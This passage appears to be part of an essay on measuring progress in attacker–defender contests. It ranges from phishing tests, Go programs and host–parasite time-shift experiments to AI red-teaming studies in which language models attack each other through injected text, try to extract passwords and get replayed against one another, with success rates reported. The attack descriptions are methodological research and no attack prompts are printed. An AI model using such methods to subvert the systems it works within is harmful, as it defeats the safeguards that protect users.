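Even when both sides improved, the attacker gained 25 points against one defender and 20 against the other. This difference looks like a modest interaction when measured in points, but it almost disappears in log-odds, where the gains are 1.02 and 0.98. If the new attacker's success rate against the old defender were 64% instead of 65%, the gains would be equal in log-odds but still differ in points.

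The two scales give different results because the same step in log-odds changes the percentage a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Even which of two gains is larger can depend on the scale. An attacker that goes from 2% to 6% against a careful workforce gains 4 percentage points, and one that goes from 50% to 60% against a careless workforce gains 10. But the first attacker's odds of success roughly triple, while the second's increase by a factor of 1.5.

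Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, give an example from lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, the risk was 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos alone, 21.7 times as high for those who only smoked, and 43.1 times as high for people exposed to both. The last figure would be about 221 if the two effects multiplied and about 31 if they added, and the data could not rule out 31. So asbestos and smoking interact on a multiplicative scale but perhaps not on an additive one. The researchers who collected the data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to quit smoking. The additive scale was the right one for that question because it measures extra cases of cancer.

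A head of security should probably use percentage points for the same reason, since 20 points among 2,000 employees is 400 people. A tester who wants to predict how an attacker will do against other defenders needs a scale on which the attacker's gain stays about the same across defenders. The tester has to check whether log-odds, which may be such a scale, meets that condition.

Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. In the history where the attacker changed tactics, the gain against the old defender is zero on any scale, while a rise from 20% to 40% is a gain on any scale that keeps percentages in order. Nor can changing the scale remove an interaction in which the effect reverses. Berrington de González and Cox cite a type of hormone therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. If one attacker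 does better against trained staff and another against untrained staff, no scale will show which is stronger in general.

### Information that would separate the two

If the model is right, the tester needs only one more pairing. Suppose the old attacker succeeds 20% of the time against the new defender. The defender's resistance must then have risen by 0.98, and the attacker's strength must have risen by the same amount, because the current-pair result did not change. The model predicts that the new attacker would succeed 64% of the time against the old defender, and the tester can check this by running that fourth pairing. A result of 65% would support the model, while 40% would show that the attacker's gain depends on the defender.

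Testers often cannot run these exact pairings, but several other kinds of information can take their place. Each requires an assumption.

With a **frozen defender**, *d* stays the same, so any change in the success rate comes from the attacker. This assumes that the copy really is unchanged, including any outside services it relies on. Ordinary AI benchmarks work this way because a fixed list of questions does not adapt. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with a similar formula, capability minus difficulty. There too, the same constant can be added to both without changing the result, so the paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. One fixed point was enough because many models were tested on the same benchmarks. The data covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings, so a tester who trusts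 the formula does not need to run them all. But a series of current pairs has no overlap, so the tester would have to fix a zero point for every round.

Results against a frozen defender may also fail to carry over to other defenders, especially if developers have practiced on it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that attacks other AI models to test them. The paper found that attackers trained without an adapting defender did well mainly against the defender they had trained on.

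A **fresh sample** removes the effect of earlier testing, but the tester still has to assume that people new to the test in October are as resistant as people new to it in January were. The October group may have learned about AI phishing elsewhere, such as from the news or from training at another employer.

The tester can also leave a randomly chosen part of the defenders untested until later. Suppose the firm tests a random half of its staff in January and everyone in October, when 8% of the previously tested half click and 12% of the others do. Random selection makes the two halves alike at the start, so the 4-point difference estimates how much the January test reduced clicking. The estimate is too low if the tested employees passed on what they learned to the other half. The comparison also does not measure the effect of changes that reached both halves, such as a new warning banner.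 To measure the attacker's gain, the tester still has to assume that the half not tested in January stayed the same until October.

Each group of employees can serve as the untested group only once, so a firm with 2,000 employees would have to divide them into four groups of 500 to run four quarterly rounds. With click rates around 10%, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the firm could miss a change from 10% to 12%.

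A **benchmark attacker** runs in every round alongside the newest attacker. If its strength is always *b*, its results have a logit of *b* − *d*(*t*). Subtracting this from the newest attacker's logit cancels the defender's resistance, *d*(*t*), and leaves *a*(*t*) − *b*. This assumes that the benchmark's strength is constant and that the defender's learning works equally well against both attackers. The second assumption fails if the new attacker has changed tactics. Using the old attacker as a benchmark would then show a gain of 0.98, although the new attacker is no better against the old defender.

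The first assumption can fail when the benchmark is a team of people, who may improve with practice. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show the effect of such a mistake with a five-question exam taken by two groups. For students of equal ability, three questions are equally hard in both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An examiner who wrongly assumes that the question with the 0.8 difference is equally hard for both groups will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 and conclude that the three fair questions are biased against it. This wrong explanation fits the answers exactly as well as the true one. Similarly, if a human red team improves by 0.8 and the tester treats it as constant, the tester will underestimate the AI attacker's gain by 0.8.

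Using several benchmark attackers helps if most of them stay the same. When one benchmark's results fall relative to another's, the tester knows that at least one of them has changed, but not which. When they move together, both may have changed. In Wallin and Huang's example, the examiner can recover the truth by choosing the zero point that minimizes the total size of the differences between the groups. This works only because most of the questions were fair, which the examiner cannot confirm from the answers alone.

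A **full crossed design** tests every attacker against every defender, so it can reveal interactions between them rather than assuming there are none. The tester must be able to restore both sides to their earlier states, and running one pairing must not affect the next. The results form a table, with pairs from the same round on the diagonal. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack discuss such tables for programs that evolve against each other. They note that results are comparable only if one side stays the same, so the tester should read along a row or column. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of rounds. Twenty rounds need 400 pairings, though keeping only every fourth version would cut this to 25.

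When attacker and target are both AI models, researchers can also measure each side separately. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts attack success from the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This assumes the scores track skill at both attacking and resisting attack, which may not be true.

### Circular superiority

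A single strength score for each player also requires that the players can be ranked. They cannot be ranked if, as in rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found such a circle among programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings, used in chess, give each player one number and predict results from the difference, much like *a* − *d*. The Elo predictions had the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to capture the circular relations, the predictions had the right favorite in all three.

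One score per player can predict every win rate if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must therefore beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the players can still be put in order, but no single set of scores will predict all three percentages. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games also have a clear order but win rates that don't fit one score per player.

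Attackers can appear to improve without end when they are only cycling through the same methods. Suppose a firm's staff remember only their latest training, so they fall for 20% of the kind of lure it covered and 40% of the other kind. An attacker sends fake invoices, and the firm trains its staff to spot them. A second attacker then sends fake payroll notices and succeeds 40% of the time, while the first would now succeed only 20% of the time. The firm trains its staff on payroll notices, and a third attacker returns to fake invoices and succeeds 40% of the time, while the second would now succeed only 20% of the time. A tester who added up these gains would report 40 percentage points of progress, although the third attacker is identical to the first.

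*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders, but most amateur players could beat the attacker. A tester who used KataGo as the only defender would rank the attacker above every human professional.

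### Worst-case measures

The choice of opponent can matter just as much when testers rank defenders. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI systems that defend simulated networks, ran the same defender against two attackers. The defender scored about −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against the other (lower is worse). Yet three published rankings used only the standard attacker.

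One response is to measure each defender against the opponent that is best at beating it:

worst case for defender D = the highest *p*(A, D) over all permitted attackers A

Game theorists call the opponent that does best against a given player the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a related measure called exploitability, which is how much worse a player does against a best response than perfect play would guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is fully exploitable, while one who picks each move with equal probability is not exploitable. Circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, cause no difficulty because the measure doesn't require ranking the attackers.

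The worst case for a defender measures that defender's exposure, not an attacker's progress. The tester could instead look for the defender that best resists a given attacker. But a workforce that deletes all its mail would reduce any phishing attacker's success rate to zero, so the tester must consider only defenders who still do their jobs. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this in training by rewarding defenders for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack.

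Finding the best response is practical only in small games. Timbers and colleagues could calculate it in 30 millionths of a second for a small poker game called Leduc. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for an exact calculation, so they trained an AI system to find a good response instead. Training took a day on 68 of Google's specialized AI chips.

A trained attacker may miss the defender's greatest weakness, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. The shortfall also varies between defenders. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. The method found 99% of the true exploitability for a player who acted at random, but only 69% for one who always called. In chess it beat only an early version of one program, probably because against the others it never got the first few wins it needed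 to learn from. So when a tester finds no successful attack, the defender may be robust or the search may have been poor.

Worst-case measures can also give very different players the same score. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one fatal weakness is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns, and they suggest also recording how much training it takes to find a winning attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did this with a version of KataGo that had trained against a succession of attackers. It lost only a few percent of its games to those attackers, which made it look much safer than it was. A new attacker won 81% of its games against it after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, although the attacker did worse when KataGo searched further ahead.

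All these searches relied on a defender that stayed the same no matter how often the attacker practiced on it. But finding the most effective lure for 2,000 employees might take hundreds of trial emails, and the employees would learn from those emails too.

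## Time-shift experiments in biology and simulated evolution

Biologists who study infection have the same problem, because hosts and parasites also change in response to each other. But many microbes survive freezing, so a biologist can freeze part of a population, let the rest keep evolving, and later thaw a new sample of the old population for each test. In a time-shift experiment, the biologist exposes hosts from one date to parasites from earlier dates, the same date and later dates. The parasite is the attacker, the host is the defender, and the success rate is the parasite's infectivity, the share of hosts it infects.

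Testing hosts only against parasites of their own time can hide a lot of change. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, studied bacteria that live inside tree leaves and the phages (viruses that infect bacteria) found with them. They found that 90% of July's bacteria resisted July's phages from the same tree, and 89% of September's bacteria resisted September's. But September's bacteria resisted July's phages better than July's bacteria had, so the bacteria had improved over the summer. The phages must have improved too, or resistance to current phages would have risen. The invented two-round test showed the same pattern, with both sides improving while the success rate stayed at 40%.

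### Arms races and fluctuating selection

In an arms race, each side accumulates improvements that keep working against all older opponents, so parasites infect hosts from any earlier date, and hosts resist parasites from any earlier date.

In fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to whichever host type is common at the time. Rare types then have an advantage and spread, and the parasites adapt to those instead. A parasite therefore does best against hosts from one period and worse against hosts from earlier or later periods.

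Either process can keep results between contemporaries flat. Biologists often call this the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place, although some use the name only for fluctuating selection. A single strength score describes an arms race fairly well, because later attackers are stronger, but no such score exists for fluctuating selection, where which of two attackers does better depends on the defender.

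### Phages in the laboratory

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey ran the best-known laboratory experiment, *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage* (2002). They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* together with a phage in 12 separate cultures for about 400 bacterial generations. Every two days they moved a small sample of each culture to fresh medium, and froze samples along the way. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues summarize the results in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. Phages from two transfers earlier, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected fewer of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more. Buckling and Rainey also tested much longer intervals, and the pattern fits an arms race.

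*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that Hall and colleagues found the arms race eventually gave way to fluctuating selection, with resistance and infectivity leveling off at intermediate values. A lack of suitable mutations can't explain the leveling off, because some of their cultures did produce phages that could infect every host and bacteria that could resist every phage. Hall and colleagues' explanation was that being able to resist or infect everything came to reduce fitness too much to be maintained.

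Laboratory conditions also favor arms races. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, point out that these experiments are fairly short, start without genetic variation and use a nutrient-rich medium. In soil, where resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more, the same kind of experiment produced fluctuating selection. The presence of other bacterial species can nearly stop coevolution. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, 54% of the *Ochrobactrum* bacteria grown without other bacterial species resisted the original phage by the second week. Among those grown with other species, resistance to that phage appeared only in the sixth week, at about 4%.

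Something similar probably holds for people. Staff in a short exercise can be suspicious of every email without losing much time, and a few rounds of testing might well look like an arms race. But suspicion slows down staff who have to answer customers all year, so they are more likely to drop a precaution once the threat behind it seems to have passed.

### Water fleas from pond sediment

Pond mud can preserve past generations of hosts and parasites, much as a freezer does. Water fleas lay dormant eggs that sink into the mud, along with the spores of a bacterium that infects and sterilizes the fleas. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into 2 cm layers, each covering about two to four years. The oldest layer was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the eggs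 in each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. After a little over three weeks, they counted the infected animals.

Contemporary parasites infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for parasites from the future. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. In an arms race, future parasites would have had the highest infection rate, so the result suggests fluctuating selection.

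The overall effect was only borderline significant, and it came mainly from one of the two cores. Decaestecker and colleagues used three parasite samples per layer for that core but only one per layer for the other, where they found no significant overall effect of date. They suspect that parasites from the same layer differed so much that a single sample could not represent its period. A tester who runs one AI system per round has the same problem, because October's system and January's may differ no more than two systems released in the same week.

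When host and parasite came from the same period, infectivity showed no trend over the decades. But parasites from more recent layers produced more spores in each infected animal and reduced its number of offspring more. The harm from each success can therefore grow while the success rate stays flat. The equivalent in phishing would be a steady click rate while attackers got more money or passwords from each person who clicked.

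### Horse chestnut leaves

Koskella and Parr used leaves collected once a month from June to September 2011 from eight horse chestnut trees in an Oxfordshire park. *Phage-mediated selection on microbiota of a long-lived host* (Koskella, 2013) had already shown that leaf bacteria were most resistant to phages from the month before and least resistant to phages from the month after. In a 2014 experiment, Koskella instead exposed bacteria from all four months to September's phages. The phages did best against August's bacteria and worse against those from earlier in the summer, and they had this advantage only against bacteria from their own tree. This pattern is characteristic of fluctuating selection, and it peaked in August because September's bacteria had already begun to adapt.

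The bacteria showed an arms race, not the mirror image of the phage results that Koskella and Parr had expected. They tested 737 bacterial samples from September against 32 phage populations, one from each tree in each month. The bacteria resisted phages from all three earlier months, and resisted those from other trees as well as those from their own. One possible reason is that a phage has to fit a particular attachment site on the cell, while a bacterium that loses the site is safe from every phage that uses it. An accountant who phones the supplier about every change of bank details has a similarly general defense, unlike one who has learned to recognize last month's fake invoice.

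Four months may have been too short for the bacteria to lose their resistance. Phages typically reproduce in less than an hour and leaf bacteria in less than a day, according to Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, so phages go through many more generations in the same summer. Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, therefore studied samples from the same eight trees over four successive years. They tested 3,072 bacterial samples against phages from each year, 12,288 pairings in all. The asymmetry persisted. Bacteria from the last two years tended to resist older phages better, while phages from those years did worse against bacteria from the distant past than against contemporary ones. The differences were small,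 however, because only about 5% of the bacteria were susceptible to any of the phages.

These experiments compare whole communities, so they can't easily distinguish adaptation from replacement. September's bacteria may resist July's phages because their ancestors acquired resistance, or because resistant species replaced susceptible ones on the leaf. A time-shift experiment on a workforce, if it were feasible, would have the same difficulty distinguishing learning from staff turnover.

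### How the choice of dates changes the pattern

Gandon and colleagues use a simple model to show how much the result of a time-shift experiment depends on the interval between samples. The host has two types, each parasite infects only the type it matches, and the shares of the two types rise and fall in waves. The parasites follow the hosts with a delay. Average infectivity is then

W = 1/2 + A A′ cos(C − BD) × [sin(BG/2) / (BG/2)]²

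A and A′ are the sizes of the waves in the host and the parasite. D is the parasites' sampling time minus the hosts', so it is negative if the parasites come from an earlier time. B is 2π divided by the length of a cycle, and C is B times the parasites' delay. G is the length of time each sample covers.

Suppose a cycle takes eight years, the parasites run one year behind, and both waves have a size of 0.3. If each sample comes from a single moment, the part in square brackets is 1 and the model gives these infection rates:

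| Years between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| 8 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

With samples one year apart, these populations seem to be in an arms race. With samples four years apart, they show the pattern from the Belgian pond, and with samples eight years apart, they don't seem to change at all. Buckingham and Ashby (*Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, 2022) likewise warn that fluctuating selection can look like steady escalation over short periods. A phishing tester could make the mistake in the last row by comparing only the January rounds of a firm that repeats the same training program every year.

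Samples that cover a long period blur the pattern. If each sample pools four years, the rates of 44% and 56% become 47% and 53%. If each pools a full cycle, the rate is 50% for every pairing. This matters for the pond, where one layer of mud may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In simulations, Decaestecker and colleagues found that parasites from the near future did best, but that contemporary parasites did best when several generations were pooled.

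In the model, contemporary parasites can do best only if they trail the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues therefore conclude that the pond parasites were adapting quickly relative to their hosts, perhaps because the parasites had shorter generations or more genetic variation.

Random variation can imitate fluctuating selection when samples come from only a few dates. Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, let roundworms and a bacterium that kills them evolve together, then compared samples from three dates. They sorted the results into four patterns (rising, falling, highest in the middle and lowest in the middle) and tested whether each made up a quarter of the total. But three unrelated numbers in random order have their highest or lowest value in the middle two times out of three, so using an equal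 split as the benchmark makes noise look like fluctuation. An equal split would also be the wrong benchmark for a tester with three rounds of phishing results.

### Ancestral opponents in simulated evolution

Researchers who evolve computer programs can keep an exact copy of every generation. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller used such copies in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995) to study simulated pursuers and evaders that evolve against each other. Scores within each generation measured performance only against current opponents, so Cliff and Miller ran the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of every earlier generation. They showed each result as a shaded square in a grid, known as a CIAO plot (current individuals against ancestral opponents). They did the same for the evaders.

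If high scores are shaded dark, an arms race fills each pursuer's row with dark squares back to the first generation. Pursuers that can beat only recent evaders produce a dark band along the diagonal, with paler squares further back. If the population keeps cycling through the same strategies, the grid has stripes.

A CIAO plot covers only half of the possible pairings, because no individual meets opponents from later generations. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano filled in the other half with their master tournament in *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (1998). The best predator of every generation meets the best prey of every generation, and its score is its average result against them. For 100 generations, this takes 10,000 pairings, compared with 5,050 for a CIAO plot that includes contemporary opponents.

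Nolfi and Floreano evolved control programs for small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, and the prey could drive twice as fast. When the robots evolved only against opponents from recent generations, later robots were not reliably better in the master tournament, because each side dropped old strategies and later rediscovered them. Progress was steadier when the robots faced opponents drawn from all previous generations.

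The average score in a master tournament depends on which opponents were common. Suppose the prey spent 80 of 100 generations fleeing along the walls and 20 hiding in corners. A predator that catches every wall-runner and nothing else scores 80%, while one that catches 70% of both kinds scores 70%. The specialist wins the tournament, but would lose if the prey had spent 20 generations fleeing along the walls and 80 hiding in corners. Publishing the whole grid of results is therefore better than publishing only the averages.

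### Local, historical and global progress

Thomas Miconi argues in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) that researchers had been mixing up three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against previous opponents, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents. If *p*(A, D) is the probability that attacker A succeeds against defender D, one way to make this exact is to say that a new attacker has made

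- local progress if its *p*(A, D) is higher than the old attacker's for the current defender
- historical progress if its average *p*(A, D) is higher over all defenders so far
- global progress if its average *p*(A, D) is higher over every defender that could exist.

Local progress does not guarantee historical progress. The attackers that alternated between fake invoices and fake payroll notices made local progress every time but no historical progress after the first full cycle. An attacker can also make historical progress without global progress, because the past defenders are the ones its own lineage evolved to beat. Miconi compares this to the familiar machine learning mistake of testing a model on its training data. A researcher who reads CIAO plots or master tournaments as evidence of global progress makes the same mistake.

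A population that beats opponents from its own past can still lose to outsiders. The hardened version of KataGo, for example, rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against but lost most of its games to a new one. Buckling and Rainey saw a milder form of this in bacteria. All 12 of their cultures started with identical bacteria and phages but evolved differently, and the bacteria ended up more resistant to phages from their own culture than to those from the others. A time-shift experiment within one culture would have overestimated how well its bacteria could resist phages in general.

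The remedy is to repeat the simulation several times from different random starting points, then test the predators of one run against the prey of the others. Since the predators have never met these prey or their ancestors, the prey can serve as a validation set, which in machine learning means data kept out of training to check the result. Similarly, the 2014 and 2015 horse chestnut experiments included bacteria or phages from other trees.

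Opponents from independent runs are outsiders only in a limited sense, because the runs share a simulator, a robot body and a scoring rule. They stop being outsiders if the researcher uses the results to decide which predators to develop further.

### Revival, cost and the future

Time-shift experiments need old versions that still work. Råberg and colleagues note that few natural systems allow researchers to recover both old hosts and old parasites. Stored samples can also deteriorate. Dewald-Wang and colleagues think their oldest phages had probably become scarcer during years in the refrigerator, which would make the bacteria look more resistant to past phages than they were. They repeated the analysis without the oldest year and got similar results. Koskella and Parr had a better check that their stored phages still worked, because July's bacteria were still highly susceptible to the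 phages from June and July. An old AI attacker may similarly fail today because a website or tool it relied on has shut down, so a tester should first confirm that it still succeeds against a defender it used to beat.

When the host is a person, researchers can store only samples, such as blood. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with hepatitis C whose doctors had kept blood and virus samples over many years. Antibodies from 1990 neutralized neither the 1977 strain of the virus nor the 1990 strain. A year later, the patient's antibodies neutralized the 1990 strain but not the 1977 one. The immune system lagged behind the virus and no longer protected against the old strain. Similarly, a firm can restore an old mail filter but cannot store an employee's caution for later testing.

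When organisms cannot be stored, Gandon and colleagues suggest comparing populations from different places instead of different dates, because populations that evolve separately are often at different stages of the same cycle. A tester could similarly compare offices at different stages of their training. But the offices may also differ in ways unrelated to training, and a comparison of water fleas and parasites from distant ponds did not show the local adaptation that Gandon and colleagues had expected from the sediment results.

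In a full crossed design, the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of dates. Papkou and colleagues crossed hosts from three dates with parasites from three dates in 48 populations, which took 432 infection experiments. Six dates would have taken 1,728. Decaestecker and colleagues paired hosts from each layer only with parasites from the same and adjacent layers, so eight layers needed 22 pairings instead of 64. However, these pairings alone may not distinguish an arms race from fluctuating selection, as the one-year row of the table shows.

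The "future" parasites in these experiments come from a later time than the hosts they are tested on, but the biologist already has them in the freezer. Developers can store AI models just as easily and replay saved attacks on them, but no archive contains an attacker that nobody has built yet. Past results may not even show what kind of change to expect, since the early rounds of Hall and colleagues' experiment looked like an arms race and the later ones did not.

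## Experiments between AI attackers and AI defenders

Testers can reset an AI model far more exactly than a person or a microbe. A language model, an AI system that produces text, keeps its skills in a file of numbers called weights, which ordinary use doesn't change. Its only memory of a conversation is the text that the software sends it again with each new message, so the tester controls whether the defender can learn from earlier attacks by including or omitting that text. The tester can also copy the weights to keep a frozen defender, which doesn't deteriorate in storage as phages do.

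### Three attackers against three defenders

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Security Arena. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defender a job, lets the attacker control some of the text the defender reads, and specifies which output counts as a successful attack. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal another user's password. In another, it reviews papers for a conference and must reject one whose scores are too low.

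Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked the other two models and itself. Each pairing fought five battles in each scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to 15 attempts (which Jain and colleagues call rounds) per battle, and the battle ended at the first success. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker won, and each figure is based on 105 battles.

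| Attacker | Against Opus | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Because the defenders forgot everything between attempts, the differences within a column come from the attackers and chance. Opus was the strongest attacker overall, winning 17% of its battles, although Gemini won two more battles than Opus against the Gemini defender. The design compares attackers from one period, so it doesn't measure progress. Testing later attackers against the same three defenders would measure it, but these models run on their developers' servers, and Jain and colleagues warn that the models and their default settings can change.

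The success rate depended heavily on the number of attempts. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and the rates were still rising at the end. Repetition alone might explain some of the increase. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles on the first attempt, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would win about 5% of battles, whereas attackers won 11.4%. But three successes are too few to estimate the first-attempt rate well. The true rate could be nearly 1%, and repetition alone could then produce 13%.

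The 945 battles include only five per pairing in each scenario, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Jain and colleagues also selected and revised the scenarios after trial runs, aiming for scenarios where equally matched models would succeed 30–70% of the time. They used GPT models for these trials, which may have affected which weaknesses the benchmark covers. The overall rates therefore describe this set of scenarios and provide little evidence of how often attacks succeed on AI systems in general.

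Results also vary widely between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, attackers got the password from Opus 30 times and from Gemini 3 times. In the paper-review scenario, they succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus. Opus would therefore look worse on a benchmark with more password scenarios, and Gemini on one with more paper reviews. The ranking also changes under a broader scoring rule that searches the defender's whole output for forbidden material. This rule raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152 and reverses the order of Opus and GPT-5.4, making Opus look more vulnerable.

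### The attacker's history and the defender's memory

Jain and colleagues tested whether attackers were learning during a battle or just trying repeatedly. They gave two versions of the attacker 15 attempts each. One version could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the other started from nothing each time. Across three scenarios, two attacker models and two defender models, the version with this history won 13 of 36 battles and the version without it won none.

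This is good evidence that the attackers learned, even though 0 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. But Opus won 11 of the 13 battles, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much GPT-5.4 benefits from its history. Two of the 13 battles are doubtful because the defender was supposed to reject faulty code and the attacker had submitted a repaired version.

A second experiment let the defender remember earlier attempts in the same battle. It used Opus as the attacker, all three models as defenders, and three scenarios. Jain and colleagues also varied whether the attacker's instructions described a defender that starts afresh or one that remembers. The table shows the number of successful battles.

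| Attacker's instructions describe | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A defender that starts afresh | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| A defender that remembers | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

With the first set of instructions, memory reduced the success rate from 57% to 31%. With the second set, attackers did better against the defender that remembered, although the difference of 8 successes to 2 could easily be chance. The effect of memory therefore seems to depend on the attacker's instructions. The comparison in the top row is also less realistic than it appears, because the attacker's instructions were wrong about the defender that remembered. When the instructions were correct in both cases, the rate fell from 57% to 15%, but that comparison changed both the memory and the instructions.

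Nearly all of the reduction in the top row came from one scenario, in which the defender lists the tasks agreed at a meeting. Successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, but only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario, and stayed at 5 in the paper-review scenario. The overall drop of 26 percentage points is therefore not a reliable general estimate of what a defender learns from a few attacks.

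Repairs also helped in some scenarios and not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions about which parts of the input to trust, then tested it against an Opus attacker in six scenarios. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the paper-review scenario they fell from 13 of 45 to none, while in the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. The defenders would therefore appear to have become immune if a tester used the paper-review attacks as a benchmark, but unchanged if the tester used the password attacks.

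### Replaying saved attacks

A tester can also save the attacks themselves and replay them later. Jain and colleagues replayed the full message sequence from each of 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models. The replays worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model each attack had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two models.

A third of the replays on the original target failed even though the defender had no memory of the first attack. Models vary their replies at random, so an attack that worked once may have been lucky. The replay also used more general instructions for the defender and a stricter rule for success. A firm that saved its successful attacks in January and replayed them in October could therefore see a 33% failure rate without any defender adaptation. It could avoid mistaking these failures for adaptation by also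 replaying the attacks in January, which would show how many fail when nothing has changed.

The 12% average for the other models covers very different success rates. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Saved attacks also can't adjust to the target's replies, so when they fail against a new defender, the attacker that wrote them might still succeed by writing something else, especially since the attacker's history made such a difference in the earlier experiment.

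### Training against a fixed or changing defender

In Security Arena, the models' weights never changed. Developers can also co-train an attacker and a defender, updating each to do better against the other. The success rates recorded during this training are current-pair results, so they combine the attacker's progress with the defender's.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that co-training made attackers effective but tended to reduce the variety of their attacks. To investigate the cause, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared a co-trained attacker with one trained against a frozen defender.

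In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests that the defender was supposed to refuse. Another model judged whether each attack worked, and training made successful attacks more likely. The defender never changed in the frozen arm. In the co-trained arm, Tava updated the defender after every second iteration, teaching it to refuse attacks that had worked while still answering harmless requests.

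After every iteration, the attacker also wrote eight development attacks for each of 26 requests that Tava kept out of training. Tava always scored these attacks against the original, untrained defender, even in the co-trained arm. Otherwise the co-trained attacker would have faced a harder target than the other attacker, and a low success rate could have meant either a weak attacker or a well-trained defender.

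Tava measured variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. Scores are relative to the attacker before training, so a score of 1 means the attacker kept all its variety.

| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender |
|---|---|---|
| Variety at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 |
| Variety at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
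| Success against the untrained defender, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% |
| Success against the untrained defender, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% |
| Success in training against the current defender, iterations 21–24 | 57–65% | 51–67% |

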